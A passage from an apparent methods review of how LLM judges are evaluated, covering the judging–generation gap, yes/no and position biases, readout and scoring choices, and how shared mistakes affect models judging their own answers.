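| No skill at either task | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect at both tasks | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Perfect judge, 50% generation | +50 | 0 | +50 |

The raw gap counts every correct answer equally, even if a guesser could have produced it. Subtracting chance fixes this for unskilled models but limits the judging score to 50 points, so no model that generates more than half its answers correctly can have a positive gap. Rescaling gives sensible results in all three cases, but it assumes that a score halfway between chance and perfect represents the same level of skill in judging as in generating.

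A simple account of guessing makes that assumption reasonable. Suppose GPT 5.4 can judge any score correctly for a share $k$ of the games, and on the rest accepts a share $g$ of candidates at random. Then it accepts correct scores at a rate of $k+(1-k)g$ and rejects wrong ones at a rate of $k+(1-k)(1-g)$, so $J$ equals $k$ whatever the value of $g$. The NBA figures fit $k$ = 68% and $g$ = 37.5%. If so, the model can judge 68% of the games but produce the score of only 50%, a difference of 18 percentage points.

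Under signal detection theory, the same rates give a $d'$ of 2.02, and $J$ would have been different with another threshold, as it was for the neutral and lenient judges. The theory also allows a rough comparison with generation. Suppose a model produces a score by picking the most plausible of $N$ possible scores, and each wrong one seems as plausible to it as the altered scores in the test. A model with this sensitivity would then be right half the time if $N$ were about 30. Nobody has measured $N$, but GPT 5.4 generates better than its verdicts would predict if it in effect chooses among more than 30 scores, and worse if it chooses among fewer.

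Varying the willingness to accept an answer traces an ROC curve. The curve is straight under the knowing-or-guessing account and bowed under signal detection, but a single pair of rates fits both.

The result also depends on $\alpha$. If only one in ten proposed scores is wrong, GPT 5.4's verdicts are right 81% of the time, but accepting every score would be right 90% of the time. If the baseline is a guesser that adapts to $\alpha$, the rescaled gap is positive only when about 34% to 71% of the proposed scores are wrong. This baseline is hard to beat because the guesser knows the base rate, which the model was not given.

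In practice, the sign of the corrected gap may not matter much. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about a 2013 score, one of whom is right. Multiplying the rates, they find that GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both 10%, and neither 17.6%. When it accepts only one score, that score is therefore right about 97% of the time, so its verdicts are useful even if the corrected gap is −16.

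The choice of correction matters more for comparisons between models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, widens the gap. That conclusion uses the raw gap. The last column below rescales their averages over share prices, NBA scores and lottery numbers:

| Model, from large to small | Generation | Balanced accuracy | Raw gap | Rescaled gap |
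|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | +28 | +1 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | +33 | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | +39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | +18 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | +20 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | +31 | −2 |

The raw gap grows as the models get smaller because generation accuracy falls towards 0%, while balanced accuracy falls only towards 50%. After rescaling, five of the six models have almost no average gap, and the gap doesn't widen in either family. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest raw gap, but it showed no skill at either task. It also refused many generation questions, whereas none of the models refused to give a verdict. These averages can hide positive gaps on particular topics and years, such as the 2013 games, so they don't show that the models never judge better than they generate. But rescaling does remove most of the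 evidence that distillation widens the gap.

### Do judges lean towards acceptance?

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of a yes-bias. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judge whether each piece of feedback from the 14 models was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time, compared with about 91% for a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25%.

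Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate, 53.5%, and the lowest acceptance rate, 83.8%. Its balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 60.5% for the judge with a 96% acceptance rate and a 25% rejection rate. But by the formulas above, both have a $d'$ of about 1.1, with a criterion of −0.4 for Gemini and −1.2 for the other judge. If the equal-spread assumption holds, Gemini was about as good as the other judge at telling valid feedback from invalid, but less willing to accept feedback.

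Combining judges does little to reduce a bias they share. When Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of all 14 judges, they rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Counting feedback as invalid when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, with an acceptance rate of 95.5%.

The frontier models that Davidson and colleagues tested show how much the bias varies. The table gives acceptance and rejection rates, again averaged over the three topics:

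| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82% / 64% | 90% / 61% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 71% / 54% | 91% / 43% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 49% / 29% | 69% / 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% / 83% | 86% / 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% / 75% | 90% / 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% / 56% | 63% / 63% |

At low effort, the smaller Gemini models' rejection rates fell much more than their acceptance rates. In the GPT family, both rates fell by similar amounts, and the difference between them stayed close to 20 points. More reasoning increased this difference at every size of GPT 5.4, but removed it in the smallest Gemini model and hardly changed it in the two larger ones.

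Bias and sensitivity sometimes increased together. For GPT 5.4 Mini, the extra reasoning raised balanced accuracy by only 4 points. But if the averages are treated as coming from a single task, $d'$ rose from 0.65 to 1.16, while the criterion moved further toward yes, from −0.23 to −0.76. Someone who looked only at balanced accuracy would miss most of the gain in sensitivity.

A model's bias can also change with the subject. GPT 5.4 leans towards acceptance on average, but on the 2013 basketball games it rejected false scores more reliably than it accepted true ones. When a model lacks the information to judge a statement, it may rely on a guess about the base rate of true statements. In one response about an old lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in prompts like this usually match the historical record, and treated the statement as true. In another, it reasoned that such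 specific numbers were probably made up to test it, and treated the statement as false.

Some judges are strongly biased towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. The judges could always see customer reviews that revealed the fault. Chen and colleagues varied the account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work, and whether each customer review was labelled with the restaurant it described. The judges caught over 99% of the bad recommendations in every version. But as the account got more detailed, the most affected judge went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. If it caught every bad one, its balanced accuracy fell from 71% to 52%, while its score on a test containing only bad recommendations would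 have stayed at 100%.

The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, and the two Claude Opus models barely changed. It arose partly because the judges often couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review was about. Labelling the reviews reduced the wrongful rejections but didn't eliminate them. The prompt also told the judges they were quality-control reviewers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have encouraged rejection. This experiment and the one with student programs differ in too many ways to show what determines the direction of the bias, but they rule out a yes-bias common to all judges.

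### Saying "yes" and accepting an answer

So far, a yes-bias has meant a tendency to accept the candidate, but a model may also favour the word "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. He compared a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", with questions that asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that a clause was valid. He concluded that models favour "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, but found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

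His English counts don't fully support that conclusion. In the neutral version, the option that later became "yes" always came first, so a preference for the first option would produce the same shift. For the "disagree" questions, he compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second neutral option, although "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first. A more direct check is to add the share of "yes" answers to "do you agree" and to "do you disagree", which should total 100% for a consistent model. The total is 98% for GPT-4o and between 120% and 130% for the other four models, which suggests that those four lean towards "yes".

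*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates more of the possible causes. Huang gave ten frontier models a set of moral dilemmas and varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the largest possible bias. The word itself contributed 0.70 and its position 0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for affirming or denying what the question proposed.

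GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite pattern. Its total pull with "yes" and "no" was 0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. In a yes/no question, the word and the verdict always occur together, so opposing pulls from the two can cancel out and make the model look unbiased.

The meaning of "yes" also depends on the language and the form of the question. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models about up to 105 moral stories in six languages, wording each question with opposite terms such as "wrong" and "right". If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether an act is wrong, and "no" 82% of the time when asked whether it is right, they take the average, 71%, as its judgment that the act is wrong and half the difference, −11 points, as its bias. For plain questions, the bias favoured "no" in all 48 combinations of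 model and language and averaged −11 points.

Negative questions caused a different problem. After a question like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% after plain questions. A language model classified the sentences, and its labels matched those of native speakers on 95.5% of 400 replies. In English, "yes" after "Don't you think...?" nearly always went with agreement, but after "Do you not agree...?" it usually went with "I do not agree". For one Japanese question of this kind, three models mostly used "yes" in one sense and three in the other. A program that checks only the first word would record these differences in usage as differences in judgment.

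Both studies by Huang used moral questions, which have no reference answers, so they do not show how much these biases lower the accuracy of verdicts on facts or mathematics. A bias that determines a model's answer to a moral dilemma may not change its verdict on a question it can answer reliably.

### Keeping bias out of the gap

The most useful control is to pair a true and a false version of each item, as Davidson and colleagues do with the basketball scores. This sets the base rate at 50% and means that the acceptance and rejection rates come from the same questions. Researchers who use sampled answers can only approximate this control. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had to accept uneven sets of true and false answers on very easy and very hard problems. They also counted an unreadable verdict as half right, so a judge that never finishes its verdicts scores 50%, the same as one that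 guesses.

A second control is to ask about each candidate in both directions. In their training experiments, Davidson and colleagues asked once whether an answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect. This separates two kinds of bias that look identical with a single question:

| Judge | Asked "Is it correct?" | Asked "Is it incorrect?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Accepts 50%, rejects 50% |
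| Always accepts the candidate | Accepts everything | Accepts everything | Accepts 100%, rejects 0% |

Averaging over the two questions cancels both a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. Any remaining difference between the acceptance and rejection rates reflects how the model judges the candidate answers. Negative questions such as "Isn't this answer correct?" should be avoided, because it may be unclear what a "yes" affirms.

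Results should include both rates, since the same balanced accuracy can come from a lenient, strict or neutral judge. Readers can use these rates with the generation score to calculate the raw gap, the rescaled gap and the result at any base rate. It also helps to include the scores that always accepting and always rejecting would get on the same candidates.

A threshold-free score can show whether a judge's low balanced accuracy comes from a lack of information or a badly placed threshold. It is computed from graded scores, which can be the probability that the model assigns to "correct", a confidence rating, or the share of repeated runs in which it accepts the candidate. With paired items, the simplest threshold-free score is the share of pairs in which the true version gets the higher graded score. If this share is high but balanced accuracy is low, a different threshold may fix the verdicts.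 Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on separate labelled data, because a threshold fitted to the test candidates would make the judge look better than it is.

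## How the question to the judge is worded and read out

A judge's recorded choice can depend on features of the test that have nothing to do with the quality of the candidates. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between 4,042 and 3,942 as the product of 47 and 86. Four such features can matter:

- *Position.* The model may favour whichever option comes first.
- *Label.* The model may favour "A", wherever the option with that label stands.
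- *Response form.* The researcher may ask for a letter, for the number itself, or for some reasoning followed by a letter, and a model may handle one of these better than another.
- *Readout.* The researcher may use the text that the model writes, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next word.

Position and label usually change together, because labels run in alphabetical order. A researcher can separate their effects by labelling the first option "B" and the second "A". If a model that favoured the first option under the usual labels still favours it, the model has a position preference. If it switches to the second, it has a label preference.

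### A judge that prefers the first answer

Suppose a model judges one correct and one wrong candidate answer for each problem. It recognises the correct one on 40% of the problems and picks the first candidate on the rest. The same model generates a correct answer to 60% of the problems.

| How the researcher scores the judge | Selection score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate always first | 100% | +40 |
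| Correct candidate always second | 40% | −20 |
| Both orders, averaged | 70% | +10 |
| Both orders, with credit only if the judge is right both times | 40% | −20 |

The last two rows are calculated from the same choices. The average is the accuracy to expect from one choice with the answers in a random order. The stricter score is the share of problems on which the judge is right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random each time would get 50% on the average and 25% on the stricter score.

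Showing each pair once in a random order also gives 70% on average. But the result on 60% of the problems then depends on which order was drawn, so with 100 problems the ordering alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 4 points. Showing each pair in both orders removes that noise but doubles the number of judgments.

Averaging scores over both orders treats the positions equally, but it doesn't recover any ability that the bias has hidden. Suppose another judge favours the correct answer by 2 to 1 based on content, and favours "A" over "B" by 4 to 1 regardless of content. If these odds multiply, it favours "A" by 8 to 1 when "A" is correct and by 2 to 1 when "B" is correct. It picks "A" both times and scores 50%, the same as a guesser. Comparing its probabilities across the two orders would still reveal the right answer, because they favour "A" less strongly when "A" is wrong.

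### How researchers found and corrected the bias

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare chatbots' answers to 80 questions. The prompt told both judges not to let the order of the answers affect them, but it still did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT as the judge favored the second answer, and Vicuna won on 2.5% of questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

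Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions and ChatGPT's on 66. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, its verdict changed on only 4. GPT-4's verdict was also more likely to change when its scores for the two answers were close. Order effects are therefore likely to be largest for wrong answers that are hard to tell from correct ones.

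Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. They asked the judge to explain itself before giving scores, averaged its scores over both orders, and had people decide the questions on which its verdicts varied most. The explanation alone raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators from 52.7% to 56.5%. Agreement reached 60.9% with six explained judgments in one order and 62.5% with three in each order. That last gain is about one question in 80, so it is weak evidence that swapping the order raises accuracy. ChatGPT's agreement was 55.6% with six judgments in one order and 58.7% with three in each. When people also decided 20% of the questions, agreement rose to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT, but these figures include the people's decisions. The annotators agreed with their own majority only 71.7% of the time on average, which shows that some of these comparisons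 were hard.

In this experiment, the first answer was also labelled "Assistant 1". Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, pointed out that the judges might have preferred the label rather than the position. They tested 20 models on multiple-choice benchmarks and began by moving every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% with the correct answers at A and fell to 41.2% with them at D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best at C, with 74.2%, and worst at D, with 60.9%. With all the correct answers at A, llama-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo, which had led by 14 points on the original questions.

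To separate the two causes, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the label of the correct answer, calculated accuracy for each group, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the labels, so that "B" could appear anywhere in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that label preference was the main cause, and that position preference was real but irregular.

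The evidence is clearest for GPT-3.5-turbo. For the open models, removing the labels also changed how the answer was read out, because Zheng and colleagues then compared the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of the letters. Accuracy usually fell after this change. Some models, including llama-30B and falcon-40B, still had a marked position preference without labels.

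Their correction, called PriDe, starts from the assumption that label preference and judgment multiply:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{label } i)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label } i)\times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at label } i).$$

PriDe first takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and rotates the options so that each one appears once under every label. It then averages the logarithm of each label's probability over the rotations. Every label has carried every option once, so the content contributes the same amount to each average, and the differences between the averages show the model's preference among the labels. PriDe averages this preference over the sample and divides the model's probabilities on all the other questions by it. Those questions need only one run each.

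The judge that favoured "A" by 8 to 1 in one order and 2 to 1 in the other has a label preference of 4 to 1, the geometric mean of the two ratios. Dividing each ratio by 4 leaves 2 to 1 for "A" in the first order and 2 to 1 for "B" in the second. This correction makes the judge right in both orders without using the reference answer.

The method removes position preference along with label preference, because each label always has the same position in an ordinary list. It assumes that the preference is the same for every question and that the order doesn't affect how the model judges the content. The first assumption held reasonably well across subjects, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when Zheng and colleagues estimated the preference on one kind of question and applied it to a very different kind.

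### How much order matters for newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving test with newer models. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the best and worst of the four answer positions on English MMLU. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first, and their prompts contained either no worked examples or five. None used the extended "thinking" mode.

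| Model | Immediate, no examples | Immediate, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position. The smallest model is clearly more sensitive than the rest, but Qwen3-235B was more sensitive than Qwen3-8B when it answered immediately. In this table, reasoning predicts sensitivity better than size does, except for GPT-5.2. The smallest values may be noise, since the difference between the best and worst of four scores can never be negative. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting barely helped GPT-3.5-turbo.

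The worked examples could add their own bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 1.6 points to 10.1 when the prompt contained five examples without reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that one cause may be an uneven spread of correct answer letters in the examples, which a researcher can easily prevent.

A model with little bias in English may still have a large bias in another language. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, GPT-5.2's difference was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-30B's was 27.5 points in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode reduced its bias, and Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune. But they tested only two such models on multiple choice, and one of them had little bias to begin with.

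Answering a multiple-choice question is a form of selection, so these figures apply directly to selection scores on short exam options. They are less informative about choices between full solutions, which are longer and may be much closer in quality. The labels also stayed in alphabetical order, so the results do not show whether newer models prefer positions or letters.

### When answering the question is itself the difficulty

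The readout can be wrong even when the model's choice is sound. Zheng and colleagues took the most probable label as an open model's answer and the first generated word as GPT-3.5-turbo's, which was the usual practice at the time. If a model replies, "A quick calculation gives 4,042, so the answer is B," a program that reads only the first word records A. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that the first word is no longer a reliable guide to the answer because newer models give more nuanced responses.

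Reading probabilities has an advantage with models that follow instructions poorly. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the idea of *task demands* from developmental psychology. A child may know something but fail a test of it because the question is confusing or requires too much memory. Hu and Frank asked whether the format of a test hides the abilities of weaker models in the same way, and whether it affects them more than it affects stronger ones.

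The researchers tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Using digit-pattern puzzles and word problems with a tempting wrong answer, the researchers compared *production*, in which the model writes an answer, with *forced choice*, in which they check which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability. They also compared direct probability measurements with *metalinguistic* questions, which ask the model about language. For example, the direct test of grammar compares the probabilities of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The metalinguistic test shows both sentences, asks which is more grammatical, and compares the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

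The less demanding method generally gave better results, but its advantage tended to be smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for the digit puzzles, grammar ($p=0.046$) and predicting the last word of a passage ($p=0.005$), but not for the word problems. The Pythia models were mostly an exception. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training. On both the digit puzzles and word prediction, the less demanding method showed good performance earlier in training.

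Hu and Frank compared production with forced choice by measuring the difference in log odds, but they did not correct for guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets some forced choices right, but it almost never writes the right answer. If it scores 50% on forced choice and 1% on production, the difference is 4.6. For a capable model that scores 80% on forced choice and 50% on production, the difference is 1.4. Guessing alone could therefore make the difference shrink as models get larger. The language tests are more convincing because guessing helps both methods equally, although Hu and Frank used only one wording for each metalinguistic question.

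To give a verdict on a candidate, as in the metalinguistic test, the model has to understand the request and report a judgment in the required form. A small model may fail at this even if its probabilities distinguish correct from wrong answers. The measured gap between judging and generating can then grow with model size because larger models are better at taking the test. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap tended to be larger for stronger models, but their data do not show whether this is the reason or whether discrimination really improved.

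They did check whether better prompts would help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they doubled and then tripled the number of worked examples in the selection prompt. The gap for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat model went from −2.8 points to −1.4 and then +0.1, while the gap for the 13-billion-parameter version went from −5.5 to −5.9 and then −6.8. Adding written reasons to the examples on two other benchmarks made little difference. The prompts they tried changed individual gaps by a few points in either direction but did not reveal a large hidden ability to select. This check covered only the LLaMA-2 Chat family, whose models are now old.

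### Corrupted solutions that kept their answers

The readout produced an apparent finding about 17 model measurements in *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a 2026 workshop paper. The paper set out to test a proposal for training a model on its own judgments, which works only if a base model is better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it. The researchers *pre-registered* their test, meaning they fixed the design and the decision rule in advance. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 51 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The test failed on every criterion, so they cancelled a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, as the rule required.

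They then looked for the same weakness in other models with a different test, which they had not pre-registered. In outline, such a test gives a model a problem $q$ and a worked solution, and measures the probability of a fixed final answer $a$. It compares a sound solution $c$ with a corrupted one $\tilde c$:

$$\Delta=\log P(a\mid q,c)-\log P(a\mid q,\tilde c).$$

If the model detects the error, the answer should become less probable and $\Delta$ should be positive. $\Delta$ was close to zero in 17 measurements on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers interpreted this as a general limit on how well such models can discriminate.

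A reviewer found that the corrupted solutions still displayed their original final answers. For example, a solution might add 40 × 86 = 3,440 and 7 × 86 = 602 to get 4,042. The corrupted version changes 602 to 612 but still ends with 4,042. A model asked for the final answer can copy 4,042 from either version, so it might give that answer a probability of 99% after the sound solution and 98% after the corrupted one, for a $\Delta$ of 0.01. If neither solution displayed the total, the probabilities might be 90% and 30%, for a $\Delta$ of 1.1. With the totals displayed, the test would have given nearly the same result whether or not the model had noticed the error.

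The researchers ran four further tests. They relabelled the answers in the corrupted solutions, asked for an explicit yes-or-no verdict, varied the prompt format, and measured the probability the model assigned to each successive piece of the solution. Models were sensitive to the content of the reasoning at every scale the researchers could confirm. Instruction tuning made the verdicts about five times as discriminating, and the text became less predictable at the error on every problem. The researchers withdrew part of their claim about a general limit.

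*Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, which appears to describe an extended version of the same study, applies the four probes to eleven model configurations. Two of the probes gave a positive signal for every model and every problem. On the explicit verdict test, all the Qwen models and the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning passed, but the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. Five minutes of training on 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels raised the Llama model's score on this test from zero to +2.67. The researchers conclude that the model could already detect the errors but couldn't express this as a verdict.

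That reading is plausible and fits what Hu and Frank found about task demands. However, a model that predicts text can give an unexpected number a low probability without assessing whether the solution is correct. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that correctness is a poor match for what base models learn to do, which is to predict text. The 1,000 examples might also have taught the Llama model to spot this kind of corruption, not just to answer yes or no. A test on mistakes that models make naturally would help distinguish these explanations.

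The pre-registered test still fails after all the corrections. If the small model never produces a correct solution to any of these 51 problems, a method that needs such solutions from it cannot work, however well the model detects errors in solutions by others. The probes do not rule out methods that use only the detection signal.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) provides separate evidence that a visible answer can dominate such tests. It examines experiments that corrupt part of a solution to find out which steps a model relies on. Corrupting the last third of solutions to GSM8K problems lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points. With just the line stating the final answer removed, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. When given correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 63% to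 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B.

The workshop's test can still mislead for large models, despite the drop with size. Garcia's conflicting answers were wrong, so a strong model could reject them by following the reasoning. The workshop's corrupted solutions kept the original final answer. A model would give that answer a high probability whether it copied it or solved the problem afresh, so the probability wouldn't show whether the model had noticed the error in the steps before it.

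### Scoring outputs that contain no usable answer

A judge sometimes gives no usable verdict, for example because it reaches the length limit while still reasoning. The researcher then has to choose how to score that output. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are unusable in each task. Among the usable ones, 80% of its generated answers are correct, and it accepts 90% of correct candidates and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If an unusable generated answer scores zero, as it usually does, the model's generation accuracy is 72%.

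| Treatment of an unusable verdict | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 81% | +9 |
| Count it as half right | 86% | +14 |
| Count it as a rejection | 86% | +14 |
| Leave it out | 90% | +18 |

The scoring rule alone doubles the gap. Leaving out unusable outputs in both tasks would give a gap of +10, but this can introduce a different bias, because reasoning is more likely to run out of space on hard problems. Counting unusable verdicts as rejections gives the same balanced accuracy here as half credit, but it makes the judge look stricter than it is, accepting 81% of correct answers and rejecting 91% of incorrect ones.

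Half credit, the rule that Zhou and colleagues use, gives the judge the score it would get by guessing. A score of zero does much the same for generation, where a guess is almost never right. The two rules are therefore consistent if the researcher also rescales the judging score so that a guesser gets 0. Without rescaling, half credit favours judging. In the example, generation and rescaled judging both score 72%, and both score 80% among the usable outputs alone, so the gap is zero in each case.

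Jiang and colleagues give an invalid generated answer a score of zero, but they give an invalid selection the score of the worst candidate in the pool. They describe this as lenient to the judge, but it is more lenient than zero only when every candidate is correct, because the worst candidate in a mixed pool also scores zero.

Suppose 40% of pools contain only correct answers, 20% contain only wrong ones, and in the remaining 40% half the answers are correct, so that generation accuracy is 60%. A judge that picks at random should also score 60%, a gap of zero. If 5% of its outputs are invalid, regardless of the pool, scoring those outputs as zero gives a gap of −3 points, and giving them the worst candidate's score gives a gap of −1 point. Replacing each invalid output with a random candidate gives the correct gap of zero.

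Jiang and colleagues report that the invalid rate was often below 5%, so their rule probably had little effect on most results. On TriviaQA, however, LLaMA-2 7B generated correct answers 37.1% of the time but selected them only 20.2% of the time. Picking at random would have scored about 37%, so a lack of ability cannot explain the drop. A 5% invalid rate could explain at most 5 points of it. Either the model failed to give a usable choice much more often than that, or it systematically chose wrong answers over correct ones. Reporting the invalid rate for each model and task would show which explanation is right.

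Asking the judge to write out its chosen answer instead of a number does not reliably avoid such failures. When Jiang and colleagues tried it, more of the outputs were invalid, and selection was about as accurate as before.

### Making the question fair

With two candidates, the simplest method is to use both orders. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each candidate in each position once. If even that is too many runs, a random order for each problem removes the systematic advantage of position, and using the same random orders for every judge makes comparisons between judges less noisy. Shuffling the labels separately from the candidates on part of the test can show whether the letters affect the judge's choices. The correct answers to any worked examples in the prompt should be spread evenly over the labels.

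Both the generation prompt and the judging prompt should also be tested in more than one wording. Trying ten judging prompts and reporting only the best score inflates the gap, even if all ten prompts are equally good. If chance moves each prompt's score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3 points too high on average. Choosing the prompts on a separate set of problems avoids this, and reporting the range over all the prompts shows whether the sign of the gap depends on the wording. The judge's tendency to say yes needs a separate control, which is the pair of opposite questions described in the previous section.

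The two tasks should also allow the same amount of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues have the model reason both before it answers a problem and before it gives a verdict. A smaller difference remains in the sampling. Like Jiang and colleagues, they generate answers with some randomness but take the judge's most probable output at each step, so part of a gap between the tasks could come from the sampling settings. Measuring generation again with the judge's settings would show how much.

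Garcia proposes three checks for tests that corrupt a solution. The first is to measure how often the model gets the answer from the question alone, because a model that doesn't need the solution will seem immune to errors in it. The second is to record where the solution states its final answer. The third is to corrupt every part of the solution in turn, because a researcher who corrupts only one part can mistake the location of the answer for the location of the reasoning.

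A result of "no discrimination" also needs a *positive control*, a difference so obvious that any working test would detect it. For the workshop's test, the researchers could have replaced each sound solution with a solution to a different problem and kept the original final answer. If the probability of the answer had still barely changed, they would have known before running the test on 17 configurations that it could not detect bad reasoning.

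## Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86, drops a carry and writes 3,942. A researcher then asks it in a new conversation whether this answer is correct. If the model multiplies again and drops the same carry, it will accept the answer. Another model, which tends to make different mistakes, would probably get 4,042 and reject it. A model's judging score therefore depends on whose answers it judges, even if every judge is equally good at arithmetic.

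### How shared mistakes lower the rejection rate

Take a judge that simply solves the problem again and accepts a candidate only if the two answers match. Let $e$ be the share of the generator's failures on which the judge fails too, and $s$ the share of those joint failures on which both give the same wrong answer. Then

$$\mathrm{TNR}=1-e\,s .$$

Suppose the generator and the judge each solve 70% of the problems. If their failures are independent, the judge fails on 30% of the problems that the generator got wrong. If it also spreads its wrong answers evenly over ten possibilities, it matches the candidate in a tenth of those cases, so it rejects 1 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 97%, of the generator's wrong answers. The table adds three cases with more overlap. The last column shows the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues proposed, which is the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy.

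| Overlap of failures | $e$ | $s$ | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Balanced accuracy minus generation | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 10% | 70% | 97% | +14 | +28 |
| Partly shared | 50% | 60% | 79% | 70% | +4 | +16 |
| Largely shared | 80% | 75% | 91% | 40% | −4 | +8 |
| Identical | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | −20 | 0 |

More overlap raises the acceptance rate, because the judge solves more of the problems that the generator solves, but it lowers the rejection rate by much more. The gap goes from +14 to −20 points, although both models solve 70% of the problems in every row.

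*Verification Mirage*, the study of medical image questions, measured how often models repeat themselves. When a model had answered wrongly, the researchers asked it the same question again without showing it the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old one or compatible with it. A judge that only solved the problem again would therefore reject about 21% of its own wrong answers. When the six models judged their answers directly, they rejected 29% on average, which is not much better. (Questions with only two possible answers push the 79% up, since any second mistake on them matches the first.)

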